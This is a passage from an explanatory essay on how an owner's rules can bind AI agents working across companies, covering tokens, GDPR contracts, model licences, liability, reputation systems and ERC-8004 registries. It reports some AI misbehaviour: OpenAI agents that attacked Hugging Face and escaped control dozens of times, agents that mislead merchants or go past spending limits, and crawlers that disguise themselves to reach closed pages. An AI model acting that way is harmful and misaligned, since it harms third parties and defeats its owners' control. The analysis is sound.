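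Cancelling a permission takes time unless the service asks the issuer about every request. Many designs rely on short lifetimes instead. The identity tokens in Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents last 15 minutes, for example. If a payment token also lasts T minutes and the agent can place r orders a minute, each worth up to ℓ euros, the most it can spend after the maker cancels is about

T × r × ℓ

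If a token lasts 15 minutes and the agent places one order a minute, a limit of 500 euros per order allows a total of 7,500 euros. A one-minute lifetime would reduce that to 500 euros, but the agent would have to fetch a new token every minute, so the maker's server must always be reachable. A cap on total spending at the bank would help in either case.

A signed permission also doesn't show why an agent is requesting something. The maker can write "for delivery only" on a token, and the service can compare this with the purpose the agent declares. If the agent declares "delivery", the check passes even if the delivery firm is building a mailing list instead of planning a route. Once the firm has the address, signed permissions provide a record of what the maker allowed but do little to enforce the second and third rules.

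### Whose policy prevails

The delivery firm has its own rules, which may contradict the maker's. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), a design note, is one of the more detailed attempts to handle such conflicts. It allows a call only if both sides' policies permit it.

Suppose the maker wants the customer's address deleted after 30 days, but the delivery firm keeps proof of each delivery, including the address, for a year in case of a claim. Both companies want the wardrobe delivered, but the delivery firm can't follow both policies. Microsoft's proposal calls for a refusal marked as a policy conflict. The refusal must not reveal the details of either side's rules, but it includes a reference number that people at the two companies can use to find the case in their own records and resolve it directly.

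The proposal gives each side a veto but doesn't settle whose rule is better, and using the veto hurts some parties more than others. A large haulier loses very little by turning down one wardrobe. The maker has a customer waiting, so it will probably accept the year.

The proposal might not even detect this conflict. The signed statement of the owner's constraints has fields only for permitted purposes, the countries where data may go, a maximum level of trust, an expiry time and the issuer. It has no field for a deletion period or a spending limit. When the format can't express a disagreement, whoever holds the data prevails. Here, the firm's software would find no conflict, allow the delivery and keep the address for a year.

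The receiving side also does the calculation, so the maker depends on the firm to apply the maker's constraints honestly in its software. As a partial remedy, each organisation signs its own record of the call, and the firm's record includes a hash of the maker's record. The maker could later show that the firm had received a particular request, and an auditor could compare the two records.

Under Microsoft's approach, a service that tightens its rules rejects any agent still using the old version until it fetches the new one. When the service loosens its rules, agents can keep using their stored copy until it expires, normally after five minutes, because the delay is only an inconvenience. In both cases, a call already under way continues under the rules in force when it began. The maker's own constraints, unlike the service's policy, are in the signed statement, which lasts as long as the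 identity token, so a service could keep accepting the old constraints for up to 15 minutes after the maker tightened them.

Under the proposal, the maker's trust in the delivery firm doesn't extend to a subcontractor that the firm trusts. Both the maker and the subcontractor would have to agree to an exception, and the first version would allow at most two steps. This safeguard is reasonable, but it would be awkward for a firm that finds its drivers on the morning of the job.

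Morrison's draft covers a person's agent working under two organisations' rules at once, such as that of a freelance buyer who works for both the maker and another furniture shop. If the rules conflict, the software suspends the action, and no higher authority decides between the two. The organisations can resolve the conflict only if the buyer tells each about the other, which a freelancer may have good reasons not to do.

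Millstone and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the parties. Whoever is responsible for the data sets the maximum permissions, and everyone else can only remove some of them. This works well inside a company, where somebody has the authority to set the ranking. Between two companies, the maker could decide what the delivery firm's agent may read in the maker's files, but once the address reached the firm's own database, the firm would set the maximum.

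All three designs handle disagreement by refusing, suspending or narrowing an action. That is a safe default for an order or a payment, but it doesn't help with a duty such as deletion, where the maker wants the firm to act. The only thing the maker can refuse to do is send the address. To get deletion on its 30-day terms, it would have to reach an agreement with the firm before the first wardrobe went out.

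## Contracts, licences and liability

A contract can require the delivery firm to delete the address after 30 days, and it gives the maker a claim if the firm doesn't. This requires no special software. But a contract normally binds only the parties who made it. If the firm hires a subcontractor, the subcontractor takes on the same duty only if its contract with the firm includes it. The maker's contract can require the firm to include that duty, using what lawyers call a flow-down clause.

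### Passing a duty down the chain

For personal data in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes such clauses compulsory. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. The maker is the controller of its customers' addresses. If the delivery firm is its processor, Article 28 requires a written contract under which the firm must, among other things:

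- use the address only on the maker's documented instructions
- keep it secure
- delete or return it when the service ends, unless the law requires the firm to keep it
- give the maker the information it needs to check all this, and allow audits

The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so the maker has to write its 30 days into the contract.

The firm may hire another processor only with the maker's written authorisation, and it must impose the same data-protection duties on that company. If the second company fails to meet them, the firm remains fully liable to the maker. For example, if the firm passes the wardrobe to a haulier that still has the address on day 31, the maker claims against the delivery firm and the firm claims against the haulier, so each claims against a company it already deals with.

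The EU's standard clauses for data transfers come closer than any ordinary contract to creating a duty that follows the data. These clauses, which the European Commission last rewrote in 2021, usually govern data sent from the EU to a country whose privacy law the Commission has not approved. A processor that receives data under them may pass it to someone else outside the EU only on the sender's instructions, and generally only if the new recipient accepts the same clauses. The people the data describes can also enforce many of the terms directly, even though they did not sign the contract.

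The scheme depends on the delivery firm being a processor, and it may not be one. A firm that keeps proof of delivery for a year in case of a claim is deciding for itself why it needs the address and for how long. The GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, and Article 28 doesn't apply. The firm must still delete the address once it no longer needs it, but how long that takes depends on the firm's own purpose. The maker's 30-day limit applies only if the firm agrees to it.

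### Where the chain breaks

Agents make it easier to do business without a suitable contract. The delivery firm's agent might hire a driver at seven for a job at eight, on the terms on the driver's booking site, without anyone comparing them with the maker's terms. With an hour's notice, the maker has little chance to use its right to object to a new subcontractor. Even careful companies will sometimes forget to pass the duty on. If each company passes it on nine times out of ten, the chance that it survives four handovers is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

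Breaches that nobody sees are a bigger problem for the deletion rule. Suppose keeping the promise costs the firm c for each address, and a broken promise has a chance p of coming to light and costing the firm D. The threat of a claim gives a purely self-interested firm enough reason to comply only if

p × D > c

With damages of 2,000 euros and a 1% chance of discovery, the left side is 20 euros. That should persuade a large firm whose software can delete addresses for a few cents each, but it may not persuade a haulier with one van who would have to spend an hour searching an old phone. The maker can raise D by writing a penalty into the contract, though courts in many countries reduce excessive ones. Regulators can fine a company up to 10 million euros or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's rules on processors, but they can't investigate every forgotten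 address.

Many losses are also too small to be worth a lawsuit. If a seller's misleading message costs the maker 40 euros on a load of oak, the maker will probably buy elsewhere next time. The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to 5,000 euros, which doesn't require a lawyer, but the claimant still has to fill in the forms and prove what happened.

A seller outside the EU is harder to pursue. A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others without a further court ruling, but elsewhere the maker may have to persuade a foreign court to recognise it. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad because more than 170 countries have signed the 1958 New York Convention on recognising them. But an arbitrator's fee could easily exceed the price of the timber.

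When two agents negotiate, it may be unclear what they agreed. Fisher and McCormack (2026) point out in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that each agent may keep its own record of the terms, and that nothing determines which counts if the two records differ. They propose a permanent record that neither party controls, preferably on a blockchain. Fisher runs a blockchain company and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, so both could gain business from the proposal, but the problem is real. The maker could reduce it by signing a framework contract with its regular suppliers and letting agents fill in only the quantity, price and date.

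### Licences that forbid certain uses

Developers of open-weight models have tried to attach duties to the model itself. A responsible-AI licence (RAIL) lets anyone use, change and share a model, but bans certain uses and requires each recipient to impose the same bans on the next. For example, the licence for one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibits spreading verifiably false information to harm others, which overlaps a little with the maker's fourth rule. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes Google's licence for its Gemma models, which requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derived model to include a copy of the agreement.

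In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often such terms get passed on. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of April 2025. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that use any of 9,112 popular models. They excluded projects that mention a model but don't run it in their code, and used software to read the licences in the remaining 136,375.

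| Kind of licence on the model | Share of links where the project had the same kind |
|---|---|
| AI licence with use restrictions | 0.4% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Permissive | 91.9% |

A permissive licence allows nearly any use as long as the user credits the author. Copyleft and share-alike licences require anyone who shares a modified version to use the same or compatible terms. Jewitt and colleagues count 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project, or 35.5%, as breaking the model's licence. In 85% of those, the model had an AI licence with use restrictions and the project had a permissive licence.

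The 35.5% depends heavily on how one judges compatibility. The European Commission's compatibility table gives 3.2% for the same links. Jewitt and colleagues fairly object that this table misses the terms peculiar to AI licences. But a project can also publish its own code under a permissive licence without giving anyone new rights to the model. Many of these projects probably contain only a line that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. The 0.4% is therefore better evidence that projects omit the use restrictions than that 99.6% of them broke the law. A programmer who copies such a project may never learn that the restrictions exist.

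Jewitt and colleagues calculate that the projects could fix 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence, which suggests carelessness more than defiance. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers about two million models, found the same drift from restrictive to permissive licences when people adapt one model to make another. The paper suggests that commercial and social pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of being sued.

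Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US courts would enforce many of the terms that AI developers attach to their models. A copyright licence permits something that copyright otherwise forbids, so it has force only if copyright covers the model. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a model's weights are probably not copyrightable, because an automated training process sets them, and US copyright protects human authorship and excludes purely functional things. Copyright may protect the software that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to other software.

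The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. This may work against a person who clicked "I agree", but people often upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy hasn't agreed to anything. Even with a contract, federal copyright law may override a claim that would give the developer something like a private copyright. US courts disagree about when this happens. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive than bans on building competing models, because their purpose is to prevent harm rather than copying. By December 2024, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms.

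Their doubts don't extend to the maker's contract with its delivery firm. One ruling they rely on, in the social network X's case against a data-collection company, expressly does not address contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties. It also doesn't affect privacy laws. A signed promise to delete an address is therefore much more likely to be enforceable than a list of forbidden uses in a file that nobody opens.

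### Why copyleft worked better

Copyleft licences for ordinary software also pass their terms on between strangers, and courts have enforced them. In 2004 a Munich court enforced the GNU General Public License, which covers the core of the Linux operating system. The leading American case concerns model-train software released under the Artistic License, an open-source licence with looser terms.

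Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote a free program for setting up the chips in model trains. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the program's files in a commercial product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the licence and any description of its changes. The trial court refused Jacobsen an injunction, because it thought Katzer had at most broken a contract.

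Hochberg (2008) disagreed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, writing for a federal appeals court. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user did certain things, and those words normally create a condition. A user who doesn't meet a condition has no permission to copy, so every copy infringes copyright, whereas a user who breaks a separate promise in the licence still has permission and owes at most contract damages. When a condition isn't met, the owner can sue without proving that the user agreed to a contract, and under the law at the time could also get an injunction more easily. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the case ended by agreement on February 22, 2010, so no court finally decided whether Katzer had infringed.

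Copyright binds everyone, so a copyleft term doesn't depend on an unbroken series of contracts. In Jewitt and colleagues' data, copyleft terms survived far more often than use restrictions but still disappeared in three quarters of cases. Copyleft may survive less often in this data than in ordinary software because, if Henderson and Lemley are right, model weights lack the copyright that makes a copyleft licence enforceable.

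An owner could borrow the method for its harness, which is ordinary software. If the maker held the copyright, it could license a marketplace to run the harness "provided that" the 500-euro check stays in place. A marketplace that removed the check would be modifying the program without permission. The method wouldn't help enforce honesty, though. In a 2010 case about a bot that played *World of Warcraft*, a US appeals court held that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright only if the condition concerns something copyright controls, such as copying or altering the work. Using an unaltered harness to mislead a timber merchant would at most be a breach of contract.

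### Three disputes over whose rule applies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a blacklisting from military contracts. Anthropic had set the rule itself and could enforce it by declining to supply the model, but its customer could retaliate in a way no delivery firm can.

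Courts have reached conflicting results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

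On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the government almost unlimited power over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

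The case is about the designation, so it doesn't settle whether a court would enforce use limits that a customer had signed. But the majority's reasoning should worry anyone who wants to keep control of software on another party's system, because the better an owner can enforce its rules there, the more reason a cautious host has to keep the software out.

In the second dispute, the host, Amazon, made the rule. Perplexity offers an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon wants to keep it off the site. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*), and in March 2026 a trial court temporarily barred the agent. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates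 Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). No later decision had been reported by early December. The ruling concerns only a temporary ban, so Amazon could still win at trial.

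For now, a platform in the Ninth Circuit's territory can't rely on hacking law to keep out an agent whose user is allowed in. It can still close accounts, and it may have a contract claim, most naturally against the user if the user is the one visiting the site. A furniture maker whose agent ignores a merchant's terms can't assume that the agent's developer will be held responsible.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, relying on law rather than terms written by either company. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) lists the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition, and says the state wants civil penalties and an order changing how OpenAI does business. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single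 it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court was reported to have ruled on these allegations by December 5.

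The suit matters here because a state doesn't need a contract with the company whose agents caused the harm. It can also sue when each victim's loss is too small to justify a private claim. But public lawyers have to choose a few serious cases, so they won't sue over an agent that overspends by 100 euros.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority

If the maker's agent orders 600 euros of oak despite the 500-euro limit, the order probably creates a contract in the United States. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Its definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover most AI agents. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, using an electronic agent doesn't in itself invalidate a contract, as long as the agent's action is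 legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Germany's highest civil court held in 2012 that an automated declaration comes from the person who uses the computer, not from the computer. A Singapore court also looked to the person behind the software in a 2020 case, in which a currency exchange's faulty system led two trading programs to buy from a third at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. The judges considered what the seller's programmer had known when writing the program, and the programmer had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. This test would be much harder to apply to an AI agent whose behaviour its owner can't predict in detail.

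None of these rules covers what happens when the agent breaks a limit its owner set. For a human buyer, the law of agency covers this. If the employer's conduct gives a seller good reason to think the buyer may spend 600 euros, the employer has to pay, though it can seek the money back from the buyer. If the seller knew about the limit, the employer generally doesn't have to pay unless it later accepts the deal, for example by keeping the oak.

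An AI agent isn't a person, so the maker can't recover anything from it. As Fisher and McCormack put it, an agent "has no independent legal existence", and what matters is whose authority it carries and how far that authority extends. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Judges may still borrow the rule about what the seller could reasonably believe. On that basis, the likely results are as follows, though few courts have tested them with AI agents:

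| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent spent 600 euros, and the merchant had no way to know the limit | The maker |
| The merchant could read the limit on the agent's signed permission and accepted the order anyway | The merchant |
| A marketplace removed the limit from the agent | Uncertain between the maker and the merchant, but whoever pays may have a claim against the marketplace |
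| The agent misled the merchant about a rival offer | The maker |

The second row gives an owner a reason to show sellers its limits, but the owner has to weigh this against the risk that sellers will charge up to the limit.

A small Canadian case supports the last row. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The airline was liable for failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot's information was accurate, even though the chatbot hadn't intended to deceive anyone. So the maker of an agent may have to compensate a merchant for a misleading message even if it told the agent never to send one, and the merchant wouldn't have to prove what the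 agent meant.

GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can assign liability for agents' payments, but that there is no practical way to prove what authority an agent had. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion because its identifiers could supply part of that proof, but the third row of the table supports the conclusion. If the marketplace runs the agent and keeps the only logs, the maker may be unable to show who removed the limit. The maker could ask for an attestation report before sending the agent, or keep signed copies of its instructions. Without such evidence, the maker will probably have to pay for the oak and then try to sue a company that holds all the records.

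## Reputation, registries and deposits

A timber merchant that catches the maker's agent in a lie probably won't sue over 40 euros, but it can stop selling to the maker and warn other merchants, even without access to the computer that runs the agent. For this to work, someone has to notice the breach and connect it with a name the maker will still be using next month. The news then has to reach people the maker wants to deal with and matter to them.

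The arithmetic is the same as for a contract claim, with lost business in place of damages. If p is again the chance that a breach comes to light, g is the gain from it and F is the profit lost on future business, a self-interested party will keep the rule if

p × F > g

Say a misleading message would save the maker 40 euros on a load of oak, and the merchant has a 5% chance of finding out. The maker expects to place another 50 orders with this merchant, each about 30 euros cheaper than elsewhere. F is then 1,500 euros and p × F is 75 euros, which is more than the 40 euros saved, so the maker does better with an honest agent. If the lie would save 100 euros, the threat of losing those future savings is too weak to deter it. The threat also fails with a seller the maker will never use again, unless that seller tells others.

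Reputation adds little to the rule about deleting addresses, because p is close to zero.

### Whose reputation?

A merchant could keep a record of the agent, its owner or the host that runs it. The agent is a poor choice because its owner can delete it and start another in seconds, or keep its name and replace the model behind it, which makes the old record little use for predicting the new behaviour. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares ways for agents to establish trust, recommends treating a major update as a new probationary period. It also notes that hostile text can make a well-rated agent depart from its usual behaviour mid-task.

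The owner has more to lose. The furniture maker has customers, suppliers and a registered company name. It also chose the model and wrote the instructions, so a bad record hurts the party that can fix the problem. Hu and Rong would let agents use pseudonyms for minor tasks but, when more is at stake, would tie each agent to a legal entity or to a pseudonym that still allows some recourse.

That works less well if the host caused the breach. If a marketplace altered the maker's agent so that it misled merchants, the merchants would blame the maker. Attestation might help the maker show what had happened. Owners could also keep records of hosts. One small furniture firm probably wouldn't notice if a marketplace made every agent pay 1% too much, but a thousand owners comparing prices might.

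### Cheap names

Accounts and agents can change their identities more easily than companies can. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much cooperation remains possible when anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and take a new one.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

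When players can't change names, they can punish a cheat by cheating it in the next round. The cheat has to cooperate during that round to regain its good standing. It therefore gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 afterwards, provided it is still in the game. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

2(1 − α) ≥ 1

which means that no more than half the players leave each round.

If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer. Other players can prevent this by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats, often enough that nobody wants to start again. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. A timber merchant could ask an unknown agent to pay in advance.

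Honest newcomers suffer from this as much as returning cheats do. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better. The average payoff per round is about

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If 10% of players leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and if 25% leave, it is about 14%. The loss could matter more for agents than for people, because an owner might create an agent for a single errand and then delete it.

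An entry fee can replace the dues, since a cheat would have to pay again for every new name, but the fee is hard to set. In one of their examples, some players value money at only a hundredth of what others do. A fee must exceed 100 units to deter these wealthy players, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from the whole game and will stay out. A market that charged enough to deter a large trading company from cheating might exclude the furniture maker.

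Friedman and Resnick also proposed a third party that verifies people's identities and gives each person one permanent pseudonym per market. With the right encryption, the third party wouldn't know which pseudonym belonged to whom, though it might guess from the timing. Players could refuse to trust anyone without such a pseudonym. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without revealing anyone's real name, but everyone has to rely on the third party to give each person only one pseudonym per market. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, considers verified pseudonyms as a response to abuse in online discussions, where users can also easily abandon a damaged reputation. For agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, since an owner can make as many agents as it likes.

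### One party posing as many

A party can escape a bad record by taking a new name, and it can fabricate a good one by using many names at once. For example, a haulier can invent 50 customers and give itself 50 excellent reviews. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, named this problem and showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that large systems can't realistically meet.

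A network without such an authority can instead require each participant to prove that it is separate by doing work that one computer couldn't do twice, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But if the work is light enough for an ordinary laptop, a company with 500 times a laptop's computing power can pass as 500 participants. The network must also test everyone at the same time, or even a single laptop can solve one puzzle after another under different names.

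Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because if five members have to vouch for each newcomer, anyone who controls five fake members can admit as many more as they want. Many systems that seem to work without an authority depend on one indirectly, for example by relying on internet addresses that an organisation assigns.

Verified identity deals with both problems if the party checking identities is careful. But it requires everyone to trust a single organisation, may expose people who have good reasons for privacy, and shuts out anyone without the right documents.

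### Deposits

A deposit gives a newcomer something to lose before it has a reputation. If B is the amount it forfeits after a proven breach, the earlier condition becomes

p × (F + B) > g

For a new agent with no expected future business, F is zero, so B has to exceed g/p. With a gain of 40 euros and a 5% chance of discovery, B has to exceed 800 euros, which is more than the maker lets its agent spend on an order. A small firm that dealt with ten new sellers would have 8,000 euros tied up unless one deposit could cover them all.

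Deposits do less against fake reviewers. If each reviewer must deposit 10 euros, a haulier needs 10,000 euros to create a thousand fake ones. But if it gets the money back after a month, it loses only about 42 euros in interest, at 5% a year. A non-refundable 10-euro fee would cost the haulier 10,000 euros, but would also discourage real customers from leaving reviews.

Someone also has to decide when a party loses its deposit. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees partly because a fee needs no judge. Hu and Rong warn that the judges may collude, and that a deposit won't deter someone who gains more from a breach than they would lose. They suggest small deposits for minor tasks and larger ones as the possible harm grows, but acknowledge that high deposits favour wealthy participants.

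### ERC-8004's three registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries that would let agents find and assess each other across organisations without prior dealings. The registries sit on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and nobody can change without others noticing. They launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two other blockchains a few days later.

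The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file listing its name, abilities and internet addresses. The owner holds the registration as a transferable token. Since ratings are attached to the agent's number, anyone who buys the token also gets the agent's ratings.

In the reputation registry, a client can post a numerical rating of an agent, add two labels to describe what the rating measures, and link to further evidence. The client can later mark the rating as withdrawn, but the original stays visible. Anyone can post a reply. The software blocks ratings from an agent's registered owner or operator, but the owner can bypass this by opening another account.

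The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the task with its own money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof, or use attestation. This registry is the part that could best support a deposit, because it would give the judge some evidence. But as of May 2026, researchers had found no confirmed working version on the main networks.

An earlier text on Ethereum's standards site limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and let clients rate an agent only after the agent had authorised them. The text acknowledged that fake reviewers could still inflate an agent's reputation. An agent could also have authorised friendly clients. The version in use has neither restriction. It leaves scoring to other services and leaves users to choose which reviewers to count.

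### Mostly empty registrations

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) is the first study of ERC-8004 on several blockchains. It covers every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to May 13, along with the files the records linked to and related payments. The data includes 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

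| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
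| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents listed a service, and a listing doesn't show that the service works. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and owners had registered nearly half of them in batches. On BNB Smart Chain, 85% of the agents with a usable description used one of two standard ones.

The ratings would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. Some reviewers score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, 730 ratings were amounts of revenue, some in the thousands. The registry's summary function returns a plain average, so unless a user filters by label, it might average a customer's score of 4 with $1,600 in revenue.

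One reviewer can also move a plain average as far as they like. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

brings the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. By this formula, one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero, and the registry accepts far larger numbers.

Limiting ratings to 100 would help, but not much. To raise the average to τ, a reviewer would then need

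k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, a single perfect rating was enough, at a cost of less than six cents. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it, so even there the manipulation cost far less than the business at stake.

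Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs that people were already doing this. They flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through a chain of accounts. A shared source doesn't prove that one operator controls the accounts, since a company might fund accounts for many real customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across agents, and on Base one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

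Among Ethereum agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 11 points, while on BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9. The study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

It recommends giving each label a fixed unit and range, replacing the average with a median, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Requiring a transaction would help least against an owner that pays its own agent from a second account, because the owner gets the money back. Owners would find it harder to avoid a cost that rises with a rating's influence, which Xiong and colleagues also suggest.

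Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, found similarly little activity among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, using data up to April 9. Only 67 listed a service, and only 628 had received feedback. Nineteen had a description, a service, feedback and a registration on another blockchain. One client had written 65.82% of the feedback.

OB-David's forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* extends the Ethereum data to June 9 and classifies about 95% of agents as inactive. Agents rarely rated one another. A commenter replied that agents may be dealing with each other elsewhere without recording it. That is possible, but a stranger choosing a haulier can't use ratings that nobody recorded.

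The maker could avoid most of the fake ratings by counting only reviews from merchants it already knows, but it could also phone those merchants directly. The registries would be more useful for checking specific facts, such as whether a payment took place. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) sees this as the proper purpose of blockchain records, which can make particular claims easier to audit but do not remove the need for trust.

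### What happened with robots.txt

Website operators have relied on voluntary compliance for much longer. Since 1994, they have been able to use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) to stay away from some or all of a site's pages. The host writes the rule, but the file doesn't block anything by itself, so the crawler's owner decides whether to follow the rule.

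AI companies' demand for text has strained the arrangement. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of the text in the training collections that researchers examined, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, which publishes a large archive of the web, followed the rules in the files. These organisations use recognisable names and have a reputation to protect. Crawlers in general are less consistent. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed test files on their own servers and found that compliance varied with the type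 of bot.

That experiment covered only bots that identified themselves. A crawler can also present itself as an ordinary browser, which is an easy way to take on a new name. In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to reach pages that were closed to them, and removed it from a list of verified bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Cloudflare could impose this penalty because it sees traffic to many sites and its customers act on its lists. A single site would have had trouble detecting the pattern.

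Punishing a crawler can also hurt the site. *terms.txt* reports that, according to Cloudflare, small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. A small timber merchant that refused to deal with a dominant marketplace's agents would have the same problem, since it would lose orders with little effect on the marketplace.

Cloudflare has since announced that the files it manages for customers would include a line stating separately whether crawlers may use a page for search, AI answers or training. The crawler's owner still decides whether to comply with these requests.

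### Six bases for trust between agents

Hu and Rong compare reputation with five other reasons one agent might have to trust another. One of these is a signed credential, which they call a "brief".

| Basis | Example for the furniture maker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A trade body certifies the delivery firm | The certificate may be out of date, or the issuer careless |
| Claim | The firm's agent lists a 30-day deletion policy | Nobody has checked it |
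| Proof | Attestation shows which software handled the address | The software may itself be faulty or harmful |
| Stake | The firm forfeits a deposit after a breach | Someone has to detect and judge the breach |
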